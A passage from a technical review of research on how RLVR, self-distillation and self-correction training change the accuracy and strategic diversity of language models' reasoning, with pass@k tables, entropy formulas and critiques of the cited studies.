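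Sampling can also reduce variety when no path has an advantage. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, and chance moves the shares to 60% and 40%. Each method's expected share is still 50%, since either could have gained, but entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.67 in both cases. Huang and colleagues analyse this effect in a model that trains on its own samples, all with the same reward. They prove that expected entropy falls under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, though individual steps may raise it. The proof also covers a model that receives a penalty for every sample. Most steps then raise entropy, because common answers receive most of the penalties, but the occasional drops are larger. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, entropy fell more slowly with methods that compare each reward to a baseline, as GRPO does. They attribute this to the lower noise of those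 methods.

### Accuracy and variety over repeated rounds

Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, tested repeated self-training with three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on supplied solutions. In every later round, the current model wrote 50 answers to each training problem, and the researchers used an answer key to sort them into correct and incorrect. One version fine-tuned the model on the correct answers, much as STaR does. Another used direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem and makes the correct one more probable relative to the other. The third alternated between the two.

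Accuracy rose in all three versions and usually levelled off or slipped after four or five rounds. On GSM8K, the fine-tuning loop raised Llama 2 7B from 41.6% to 53.9%. At the same time, the answers became less varied. The researchers compared 50 outputs per problem by wording, meaning and, in mathematics, the equations they contained. All three measures of variety fell under every version of the loop, for both correct and incorrect answers. The decline among correct answers matters most for the premise, because dropping wrong answers cannot explain it. However, none of the measures directly identifies strategies, and Lee and colleagues showed that measures based on wording can be misleading.

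Wu and colleagues also asked whether the later models could solve problems that the first one could not. They collected the test problems that a later Mistral 7B solved with greedy decoding but the first fine-tuned version did not. The first version solved nearly all of them when given up to 64 attempts, so the loop had mostly made the model better at selecting answers it could already produce. The result is less informative for CommonsenseQA because it is a multiple-choice test, and 64 attempts would often include the right option by luck.

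Training on one kind of problem could also harm performance on another. The researchers trained the models on grade-school problems from GSM8K, then tested them on algebra problems from MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels. Accuracy dropped substantially with both the fine-tuning loop and the alternating one. It rose with DPO, but the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened. The researchers conclude that DPO improved performance on simple problems at the expense of hard ones. The wider gap does not prove this, since it would also appear if only the easy problems improved.

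Huang and colleagues found a similar contrast after training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes through the MATH problems. Without a KL penalty, the model did best on tests that resembled its training problems, but its pass@k collapsed on Apex 2025, a much harder set.

### When pass@k begins to fall

Dang and colleagues tracked pass@k while fine-tuning two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B, for ten epochs on supplied solutions to grade-school and competition math problems. Pass@1 kept improving, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then declined. By the end, Gemma assigned most of its probability on each problem to solutions with the same sequence of arithmetic operations. The models did not write the training solutions themselves, so narrowing does not require a refinement loop. A loop that fine-tunes a model on its own approved reasoning adds to a tendency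 that fine-tuning already has.

Their explanation concerns how success is spread over problems. If a model solves every problem with probability 0.5, its pass@2 is 0.75. If it solves half of them with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.05, its average pass@1 is still 0.5 but its pass@2 is only 0.55. In general, they prove that

average pass@k ≤ 1 − (m² + v)^(k/2)

where m is the average error rate and v is the variance of the success probability across problems. Fine-tuning lowered m but raised v, because the model increasingly settled on one answer per problem, which was either right or wrong.

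The remedy they propose is to average the weights of two copies of the model, one saved after the first epoch and one saved later:

new weights = ½ × early weights + ½ × late weights

The averaged model matched the early copy's variety and the late copy's accuracy, and often exceeded them. On 500 problems from MATH, it scored 5 to 7 percentage points above the late copy when each could make several attempts and a voting rule or a separate scoring model chose among them. It was also a better starting point for GRPO, reaching higher accuracy with less data than either copy. Raising the sampling temperature also restored variety, but it lowered accuracy.

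The effect was weaker in a larger model. When the researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model for five epochs on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, variety declined, but pass@16 and pass@32 still improved, though more slowly.

### Starting models that overtake their trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) makes the best-known case that RLVR concentrates existing ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems with one or a few attempts, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about nine percentage points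 higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it at intervals. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved on two test sets. Omni-MATH is the harder of the two.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
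| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled pass@1 on Omni-MATH and barely lowered the score at 256 attempts (pass@256). The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. The choice of algorithm made little difference, with pass@256 on Omni-MATH ranging from 67.0% to 69.7% across six RLVR algorithms. Some of the trained models matched or slightly exceeded the starting model's 69.1%.

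Lucky guesses could inflate the starting model's score when it gets many attempts at each problem. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the GSM8K problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The starting model used sound reasoning at least once on 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model did so on 23 of its 25. The same pattern appears in programming, where a model is far less likely to pass a full set of tests by luck than to guess a number correctly.

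The two models also solved much the same problems. On the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model failed on four that the starting model had solved and solved one that the starting model had not. For two AIME problems, the researchers measured how likely the starting model was to write the trained model's solutions. Those solutions were among its most likely ones, as one would expect if training had selected from existing paths, though this test covered only two problems.

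Yue and colleagues attribute this limit to the size of the space that a language model has to explore. A program can discover Go strategies from scratch, but nearly every random sequence of words is nonsense, so a language model needs its earlier training to find any correct solutions. That training also determines which solutions it is likely to try.

Two further tests fit the theory less well. The researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained lower, so overly cautious sampling explains at most part of the loss. They also added a small KL penalty, which should preserve variety according to the formula for the ideal policy. Pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 dropped well below its level without the penalty. The formula guarantees variety only in the final state of a very simple policy, and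 a large network trained with a weak penalty evidently need not reach that state. Increasing the attempts per problem from 8 to 32 raised pass@128, as expected if training had been missing rare correct paths, but that run was shorter, so some of its advantage may come from less training.

### Entropy and accuracy

Researchers often use falling entropy as a sign that RLVR is narrowing a model. In 2025, Cui and colleagues, in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, reported an approximately linear relationship in which accuracy rises as entropy falls. Entropy also falls when a model merely stops making mistakes, as the prime-sum example showed, and Huang and colleagues separate this from a loss of correct paths. If J is the model's accuracy on a problem, its entropy is

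H = h(J) + J × H(correct) + (1 − J) × H(wrong)

where h(J) is the entropy of whether the answer is correct, and the other two terms use the entropies among correct and among wrong responses. In the ideal version of the algebra example, entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.45 as accuracy goes from 60% to 100%. The entropy among correct paths stays at 0.45 the whole time, so the model has lost only its mistakes.

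In Huang and colleagues' experiments, wrong responses usually had several times the entropy of correct ones, and h(J) was small by comparison. Total entropy therefore falls almost linearly as correct responses replace wrong ones. This may explain much of the relationship that Cui and colleagues found, but it cannot explain a fall in pass@k.

### Training past the point of benefit

The two phases in the table from Yue and colleagues suggest that much of the narrowing comes from training for too long. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) develop this explanation in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs. After the fifth epoch, accuracy on the training problems continued to rise, from 69% to 77%, while accuracy on a separate set of the same kind levelled off at about 72%. On two harder sets, the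 last 15 epochs raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Their argument starts from the pass@k formula. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and a model with that rate is practically certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. More training on the problem can make success more reliable, but it can barely raise pass@256 there, and it can lower pass@256 on other problems by concentrating the policy. By this standard, most of the training is excessive from the first epoch, because most of it goes to problems with at least one success. The excess grows as the model improves, with the share of training on problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts rising from 16% to 64%.

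To test this, Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. The model would learn nothing from these under GRPO, so they gave every wrong attempt a negative reward without comparing it to the rest of the group. Training then lowers the probability of the failed attempts, which raises the probability of other responses. This raised pass@256 above the starting model's on two difficult tests, while training only on problems with more successes led to declines that grew with the number of successes.

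Stopping training earlier also reduced the narrowing. On Minerva, a training method that puts extra weight on wrong attempts reached a pass@256 of 77.9% after 20 epochs and 79.4% after five, compared with 80.9% for the starting model. Pass@1 was about three points lower in the shorter run than in the longer one. Narrowing therefore depends partly on how long training lasts and which problems it uses. All these results come from single training runs of one seven-billion-parameter model.

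### Whether RLVR adds ability or concentrates it

Yue and colleagues conclude that the RLVR methods they tested did not give models new reasoning abilities. Chen and colleagues object that a falling average cannot establish this. If training enables a model to solve 10 new problems but leaves it unable to solve 30 that it could solve before, pass@256 falls even though the model has gained something.

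They looked for such gains on 976 problems from three tests not used in training. The starting model failed all 256 attempts at 265 of these problems. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of the 265 at least once, but after 20 epochs it solved only 38. By then it also no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the starting model could solve, so it solved 114 fewer problems overall.

Chance accounts for some of these changes. A model with a success rate of one in 1,000 fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so a problem that goes unsolved in one test may be solved in the next without any change to the model. A single new success is therefore weak evidence of improvement. Five successes after none have about a 3% chance of arising this way, and three of the 38 gained problems reached that number. Of the 152 lost problems, the starting model had solved 32 at least five times.

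If sampling noise were the only cause, about as many problems should have become solvable as became unsolvable. The imbalance is good evidence that training left the model unable to solve some problems it could solve before. The evidence for lasting gains is much weaker, although the model did solve some previously unsolved problems at several consecutive tests during training. Chen and colleagues are right that the average cannot rule out new abilities, but their counts show few clear cases.

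The 2025 ProRL paper challenges this premise more directly, reporting that long RLVR training took a small model beyond the abilities of its starting model. The trained model fell behind its starting model at 1,024 attempts on the leg_counting puzzles described earlier, but a result on one task doesn't refute gains on others.

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a separate report from Nvidia, shows how much a long training run can improve a model's scores when it gets one attempt at each problem. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. They used a small KL penalty and reset its reference point to a recent version of the model whenever progress stalled, so that the penalty would not keep the model close to its original state. Scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9%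 in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from better formatting, because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets. The model made little progress on some of the harder puzzles, which the team attributes to missing skills or background knowledge. The scores do not settle the dispute, because they are not compared with the starting model's results over many attempts.

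The dispute also depends on what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost every sequence of words some probability, so with enough attempts it would write any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their claim to realistic numbers of attempts. By their measure, raising a method's success rate from one in 100,000 to one in two would count as a new ability, but raising it from one in 100 to one in two would not. Both would be large improvements for someone who can make only one attempt and has no checker. The loss of a rare method matters more in research mathematics, where a proof checker can test thousands of attempts to find one that succeeds.

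These experiments support the third premise as a tendency of common training methods, and the tendency grows stronger when training continues after accuracy has levelled off. The experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and many used only 7 or 8 billion. Their results do not establish a limit on what larger models or much longer runs can learn.

Training on a stronger model's solutions can take a model beyond what it could learn from its own samples. In Yue and colleagues' comparison, a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more problems than its starting model at every number of attempts. Cai and colleagues used far fewer solutions. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems that the model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models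 of 7 or 8 billion parameters, this method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The method also changed which problems the models practised on, so the teacher's solutions may not account for the whole gain.

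## Self-distillation: a model as its own teacher

Developers do not always have a stronger model to act as teacher. On-policy self-distillation instead uses a copy of the model being trained as the teacher and gives it extra information, such as a correct solution. Training repeats four steps.

1. The model, in the role of student, attempts a problem from the question alone.
2. A copy of it, the teacher, receives the question together with a correct solution or with feedback on the attempt.
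3. The teacher writes nothing. At each token of the student's attempt, it computes its own probabilities for the next token.
4. A change to the student's weights moves its probabilities toward the teacher's at every position.

Suppose the student is adding up the primes below 20 and writes 2, 3, 5, 7 and then 9. The teacher, which has the correct solution in its context, gives 9 a low probability at that point and 11 a high one. The update makes the student less likely to write 9 there, even when it has no solution to read.

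Two papers introduced such methods in January 2026. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the teacher reads a reference solution. In SDPO, the method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), the teacher reads feedback such as the error message from a failed program, or a different attempt by the student that succeeded.

### A signal at every token

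Whereas GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, SDPO gives each token its own:

advantage = log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

This is negative where the extra information makes a token look like a mistake. In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote a Python function that returned the numbers from 1 to n. The feedback "Don't include n" changed the model's probabilities at only a few tokens around the mistake.

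Hübotter and colleagues report large gains from SDPO over GRPO. On the LiveCodeBench programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. On science questions and tool use, across two models, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. SDPO's responses were also up to 11 times shorter.

### Why common solutions gain

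Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, analyse the version in which the teacher reads a randomly chosen correct solution. Let p0(y) be the starting model's probability of writing attempt y, and p0(y | d) its probability of writing y after reading solution d. They prove that the policy closest to the teacher, averaged over the solutions it might read, is

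p*(y) = p0(y) exp(m(y) ÷ (1 + b)) ÷ Z

where m(y) is the average of log(p0(y | d) ÷ p0(y)) over those solutions, and b and Z are the penalty weight and the normalising number, as in the formula for the ideal RLVR policy. An attempt gains if reading the sampled solutions makes it more likely. Attempts that resemble common solutions therefore tend to gain most.

In the earlier example, the model uses algebra five times as often as geometry, so its teacher reads an algebraic solution five times out of six. Suppose reading a solution changes the teacher's probabilities as follows.

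| Solution in the teacher's context | Algebra | Geometry | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Algebraic | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric | 35% | 60% | 5% |

For algebra, m is 5/6 × log(0.90 ÷ 0.50) + 1/6 × log(0.35 ÷ 0.50), or 0.43. For geometry, it is −0.28. With b = 0, the best policy uses algebra in 86% of attempts and geometry in 8%, and the other 6% are wrong. Algebra is ten times as common as geometry under this policy, while the ideal RLVR policy would have kept the ratio at five. If the next round draws its solutions from this policy, 10 in 11 will use algebra.

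The ratio of algebra to geometry depends on how often the teacher reads geometric solutions and on the measure of distance. If the teacher read them half of the time, algebra would be only about three times as common as geometry. Nicolicioiu and colleagues' formula applies to the reverse KL divergence, which penalises the student mainly for writing solutions to which the teacher gives a low probability. The forward KL divergence penalises it for missing solutions to which the teacher gives a high probability, and the best policy is then the average of the teacher's probabilities. In the example, that average is 81% algebra, 14% geometry and 5% wrong, so algebra is less than six times as common as geometry. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports that in experiments on chemistry questions, reverse KL collapsed the model's entropy and hurt its performance, and concludes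 that a different divergence can prevent the collapse.

### Paths through a graph

Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested the prediction on a task where they could count strategies exactly. Each prompt described a graph with several chains leading from a start node. Every chain consisted of one kind of thing, such as birds or fruits, and ended at a shape. The model had to write a path to a named shape that it could reach through more than one chain. In the training graphs, some correct paths had 11 nodes and others 15, so a model could do well by always taking the short ones.

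The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on 16,000 graphs, with four attempts per graph. On new graphs of the same kind, self-distillation had a good pass@1, and on graphs where every path had 20 nodes, its pass@1 was better than GRPO's. But extra attempts added little. In a third test, they removed a link from the chains leading to one of the two valid endpoints, which left fewer correct paths. The self-distilled model could not solve this test at all. It also used the fewest kinds of chain across 64 attempts at a graph. GRPO used somewhat more, and GRPO with an added reward for differing from the other attempts used many more.

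According to the formula, more varied solutions in the teacher's context should help. The researchers tried this with correct paths from models they had trained to be diverse, but the students still used few kinds of chain, however varied the solutions were. The formula therefore explains only part of the narrowing. Ordinary gradient steps, which also favour the leading path under GRPO, may account for some of the rest. Robert and Qader cite this work when they advise developers to give the teacher diverse solutions, but the work found no benefit from doing so.

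### A comparison that became a before-and-after

Nicolicioiu and colleagues also trained two larger models on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science. In one version of self-distillation, the teacher read a single correct solution, and in another, three copies of the teacher each read a different correct solution. The table shows average accuracy in percent across the four subjects.

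| Model and training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation, one solution | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation, three solutions | 73.4 | 78.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B, GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation, one solution | 69.1 | 75.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation, three solutions | 68.7 | 75.3 |

For Qwen3-8B, the gap of about five points in pass@16 is larger than the variation between training runs, but the differences in pass@1 are not. Lucky guesses may explain some of the pass@16 gap, since the questions are multiple-choice.

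In the original comparison, Qwen3-8B trained by self-distillation with three solutions scored 73.4% on pass@1 and 78.5% on pass@16, while a separate Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO scored 71.9% and 83.6%. Robert and Qader quote these differences between two models as changes over time in one model during self-distillation. Hübotter and colleagues' scores for the untrained Qwen3-8B on the same four subjects average 47.5%, so both methods raised pass@1 by about 25 points. The comparison does not include the untrained model's pass@16, so it shows that the self-distilled model had less useful variety than the GRPO model, but not whether it had less than the untrained model.

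### Why token entropy can mislead

On these science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO-trained ones but lower pass@16. On the graphs, the self-distilled models had the lowest token entropy, as expected. GRPO with the diversity reward found many more kinds of path than plain GRPO, but their token entropy did not clearly differ.

Token entropy is averaged over every step, and most steps do not decide the strategy. In a 100-token solution, a single token might settle whether the model uses algebra or geometry. If a model gives each option a probability of one half and has no uncertainty at any other token, its average entropy is 0.007 nats. Another model might always use algebra but split evenly between two wordings at ten of the tokens. Its average entropy is 0.07 nats, ten times as high. Judged by token entropy alone, the second model would seem more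 varied, even though it has only one strategy.

### Losing the habit of checking

A teacher that is given the solution has little need to express doubt, and a student trained to imitate it may stop checking its work. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted how often a model used ten words that express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". On 100 mathematics problems, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning used these words 182.5 times per response, but only 8.8 times when it had the full solution in its context. Its responses were also about a seventh as long with the solution.

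They then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct responses. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%, when it had written the responses without help, but fell to 20.2% when it had written them with the solution in its context. All the training examples were correct, so the cause was how the model had reached its answers. SDPO with full solutions lowered the original accuracy by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly.

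Kim and colleagues tested whether the missing words themselves mattered by running GRPO with a penalty on each of the ten words. Accuracy fell, though by less than under SDPO. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the penalty also shortened the responses, so the harm may not come from the loss of doubt alone.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that self-distillation lowered the scores of all five models they tested, which reason at length before answering. The largest relative drop was 17%, from 37.2% to 30.8%, for Qwen3-1.7B on three mathematics competitions. With a larger model as teacher, the same student improved to 39.2% when the teacher was not given the solution but fell to 35.0% when it was, so giving the teacher the solution caused the drop. When teachers with and without the solution scored the same attempts,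 the teacher with the solution gave words such as "but" and "maybe" much lower probabilities, even in an attempt that reached the right answer. After self-distillation, the five models used words for verification 17% less often per token.

Some students picked up habits that make sense only for the teacher. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) describes models that referred to "the given solution" when they had received only a question.

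The loss depends on the task and the setup. Kim and colleagues point out that SDPO's chemistry questions come from only six problem types, for which a short, confident routine is enough. In Kaur and colleagues' experiments, the trained models matched or beat the originals when responses had to be short but fell behind when they could be long. Qwen3-4B showed no loss when the researchers turned off its long reasoning during training and turned it back on for the test.

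### When the teacher changes too

If the teacher's weights follow the student's, each round of training also changes the next round's teacher. Kim and colleagues found that even a slow update, which moved the teacher 5% of the way toward the student at each step, shortened responses and lowered accuracy more than a fixed teacher did. They describe a feedback loop in which the teacher becomes more confident as the student does. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that when the teacher shared the student's current weights, training collapsed within five steps and accuracy fell to zero, while training with a fixed copy stayed stable. A fixed teacher breaks the feedback loop, but its guidance becomes less useful as the student improves.

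### What the teacher reads

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, compared showing the self-teacher a full solution, shorter hints or only the answer. For Qwen3-8B, a hint that named a method without working through it gave an average of 68.2% on three mathematics competitions, compared with 66.7% for the full solution. A general description of how to view the problem worked best for the 4B model, and the full solution worked best for the 1.7B model. The differences are small and are between each run's best checkpoints. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) found almost no difference on the 2024 AIME, where scores were 77.3% with full reasoning, 76.8% with the answer alone and 76.9% with unreliable reasoning and the right answer.

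Larger gains have come from information about the student's own mistakes. Robert and Qader describe an experiment in which the teacher read a critique that kept the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones. The student scored 5.3 points higher than when the teacher read a reference solution. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested 16 kinds of information on agent tasks and likewise concludes that good information produces a strong signal at the student's errors. It also concludes that how much the information helps the teacher solve the task poorly predicts its value.

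In *Beyond Imitation*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) build on the same idea with Reflective On-Policy Self-Distillation (ROSD). They found that SDPO's training signal was stronger on the sound steps before a mistake than on the sentence containing it. In ROSD, the model compares its failed attempt with a correct one, writes a short note on how to repair the reasoning, and quotes the first faulty sentence. The teacher receives the note instead of the solution, and training changes the student's probabilities only from the quoted sentence onward.

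On four science subjects and a tool-use task, Qwen3-4B averaged 72.8% with ROSD, 69.9% with GRPO and 67.0% with SDPO, whose accuracy collapsed late in training. For Qwen3-8B, the three scores differed by at most 1.5 points. Both parts of ROSD contributed to Qwen3-4B's average, which fell to 69.7% when training covered the whole response and to 67.6% when the teacher read a full solution instead of the note. ROSD also depends on the model finding its own first error, though this is easier than unaided self-feedback because the model has a correct solution to compare with.

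ROSD's responses shared fewer phrases with one another than SDPO's did, but varied wording is only weak evidence of varied strategies. Zhao and colleagues report average accuracy but not pass@k, so their results don't show whether ROSD avoids the loss that Nicolicioiu and colleagues measured.

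## Training a model to revise its own answers

RLVR and self-distillation mostly train a model's first attempt at a question. Developers can also train a model to revise by rewarding what it does after reading its own attempt. Models that are only prompted to revise often miss their own errors and follow their failed drafts, but training may be able to change these habits.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) introduced a method called SCoRe. The model makes two attempts at each problem. Before the second, it reads its first attempt and an instruction saying it might contain an error, whether or not it does. During training, both attempts are scored against an answer key, but at test time the model has to keep or change its first answer without the key.

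Before it was trained to revise its answers, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of 500 MATH problems on the first attempt and only 41.4% on the second. It corrected 10% of its wrong answers but made 30% of its right ones wrong.

### Why imitating corrections fails

Kumar and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning. In one version, based on STaR, the model attempted many problems and revised its answers, and they trained it on the cases in which a wrong answer became right. In the other, they trained it on wrong answers paired with correct answers to the same problems. They also tried adding examples in which both attempts were right. The table gives percentages of all problems, with SCoRe in the last row for comparison.

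| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful revisions (STaR) | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, with right answers added | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong and right pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pairs, with right answers added | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

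Every example in the first STaR version called for changing the answer, so the examples didn't teach the model when to leave an answer alone. Adding examples whose first answer was already right stopped most of the changes from right to wrong, but it also halved the corrections. Adding such examples to the paired data stopped both kinds of change completely. The fine-tuned models often repeated their first attempt unchanged, whereas the starting model sometimes rewrote large parts of it.

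The other problem is that the training examples contain mistakes the model made before training. As training went on, the model trained on pairs corrected more and more errors in a fixed collection of those old attempts, but fewer in its own new attempts. The same thing happened in programming with Gemini 1.0 Pro. Training on pairs raised the share of another model's faulty programs that it could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when it revised its own programs, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

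### A good first answer and an empty revision

Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model trains on revisions of attempts it has just written. Kumar and colleagues tried a plain version that rewarded only the second attempt. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not grow, and in most cases the model soon stopped changing its answer on the second attempt.

This happens because two strategies can earn full reward on the training problems. A model might learn to answer 77 to the prime sum straight away and then copy it. Or it might answer 86, notice that it wrongly included 9, and correct the sum to 77. Only the second strategy helps on a new problem that the model gets wrong at first. According to the paper, the starting model already tended to keep its second attempt close to its first, which would push training toward copying. The policy settles on the strategy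 it already favours, as expected from the third premise. This counts as mode collapse because the lost strategy was useful.

The model also has few successful corrections to learn from, because ordinary reinforcement learning seldom produces a response that goes from wrong to right (*Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, 2026).

### Two stages and a bonus

The first stage of SCoRe rewards only the second attempt and uses a strict KL penalty to keep the first attempt close to what the starting model would have written. In mathematics, this penalty had ten times the weight of the ordinary one. Since the first attempt can hardly improve, the model can increase its reward only by revising better.

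The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement. If r1 and r2 are the scores of the two attempts, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the second attempt earns

r2 + 10(r2 − r1)

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward without bonus | Reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −10 |

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right on its first attempt. If it copies every answer, its second attempts earn 60 points with or without the bonus. If it instead corrects ten wrong answers and gets five right ones wrong, its second attempts earn 65 points without the bonus and 115 with it. The bonus therefore raises the advantage of revising over copying from 5 points to 55.

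SCoRe gives the model no incentive to fail its first attempt on purpose to collect the 11 points, because the reward for the second attempt never counts toward the first. The bonus therefore changes only the training signal for the second attempt. Subtracting r1, the reward for the first attempt, doesn't change which revision is best, because r1 is fixed by the time the model revises. On average, the bonus makes the second attempt's signal 11 times as strong, relative to the signal for the first attempt and the KL penalty.

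### Results on mathematics and code

After SCoRe training, Gemini 1.5 Flash corrected 29 of its 200 wrong answers on the MATH problems (14.5%) and changed about 2% of its right answers to wrong ones. Revision lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Most of that improvement came from spoiling fewer right answers, which a model could also achieve by copying its first answers. But this model had not simply learned to copy, since it also corrected some of its wrong answers.

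The gain from revision was larger on HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems from the Codex paper. After training, Gemini 1.0 Pro's first-attempt accuracy fell slightly, from 53.7% to 52.4%, but its second-attempt accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%. It corrected 32% of its wrong programs, up from 17%, and broke 6% of its correct ones, down from 9%.

Both stages seem to matter. On the MATH problems, the gain from revision was 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. Each gain is smaller than the full method's by only about ten problems, so the evidence for each part is weaker than the evidence for the whole method. A model trained only on single attempts had the best first answers, at 61.8%, but lost 2.4 points when it revised them.

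Kumar and colleagues also compared revised attempts with fresh ones, which most studies of repair don't do. With 32 solutions per problem and a majority vote, accuracy rose by 7.4 points when all the solutions were fresh attempts and by 10.5 points when half were revisions of the other half.

Accuracy rose only slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off. It would have reached about 81% by the tenth attempt if the model had kept correcting 14.5% of its wrong answers and making 2% of its right ones wrong in each round. The model had trained on only one round of revision, and the drafts in later rounds were unlike those it had learned from.

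Both Gemini models date from 2024 or earlier and are much less capable than models from late 2026. The researchers measured how often the second answer differed from the first, but not pass@k or whether a failed revision repeated the original error.

### "Try again" as the only feedback

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, measured repeated errors. They trained a small model with ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts, then gave it five attempts at each problem, asking it to try again after each wrong answer. It gave the same wrong answer all five times on about 70% of the problems it failed to solve. Published models showed a similar effect. After reinforcement learning, the share of distinct answers fell from 38.0% to 15.4% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 78.0% to 65.7% in one with 32 billion.

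A model can repeat an answer in this way even if the earlier attempts in its context don't influence it. The chance that two independent attempts give the same answer is the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers. For the prime-sum model, this is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38. If training moved the probabilities to 98%, 1% and 1%, it would be 0.96. Liu and colleagues attribute the repetition to this kind of narrowing in the weights. Without a comparison with fresh attempts, their figures can't show how much the failed attempts in the context added.

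Their remedy was to train on the whole exchange. The reward for a right answer shrinks with each extra attempt, and the model pays a penalty for repeating itself:

penalty = λ × (1 − distinct answers ÷ attempts)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Five identical answers cost 0.8λ and five different ones cost nothing. During training, the share of answers that were not repeats rose from 80% to over 90%. On competition-style mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B solved 88.5% of problems within five attempts, compared with 79.7% after ordinary training.

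On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the same model scored 75.2% before any of this training, 66.8% after ordinary training on mathematics and 85.2% after the new method. Part of that gain may come from elimination, because each request to try again rules out the model's last answer. With four options, a model that never repeats an answer will reach the right one by its fourth attempt.

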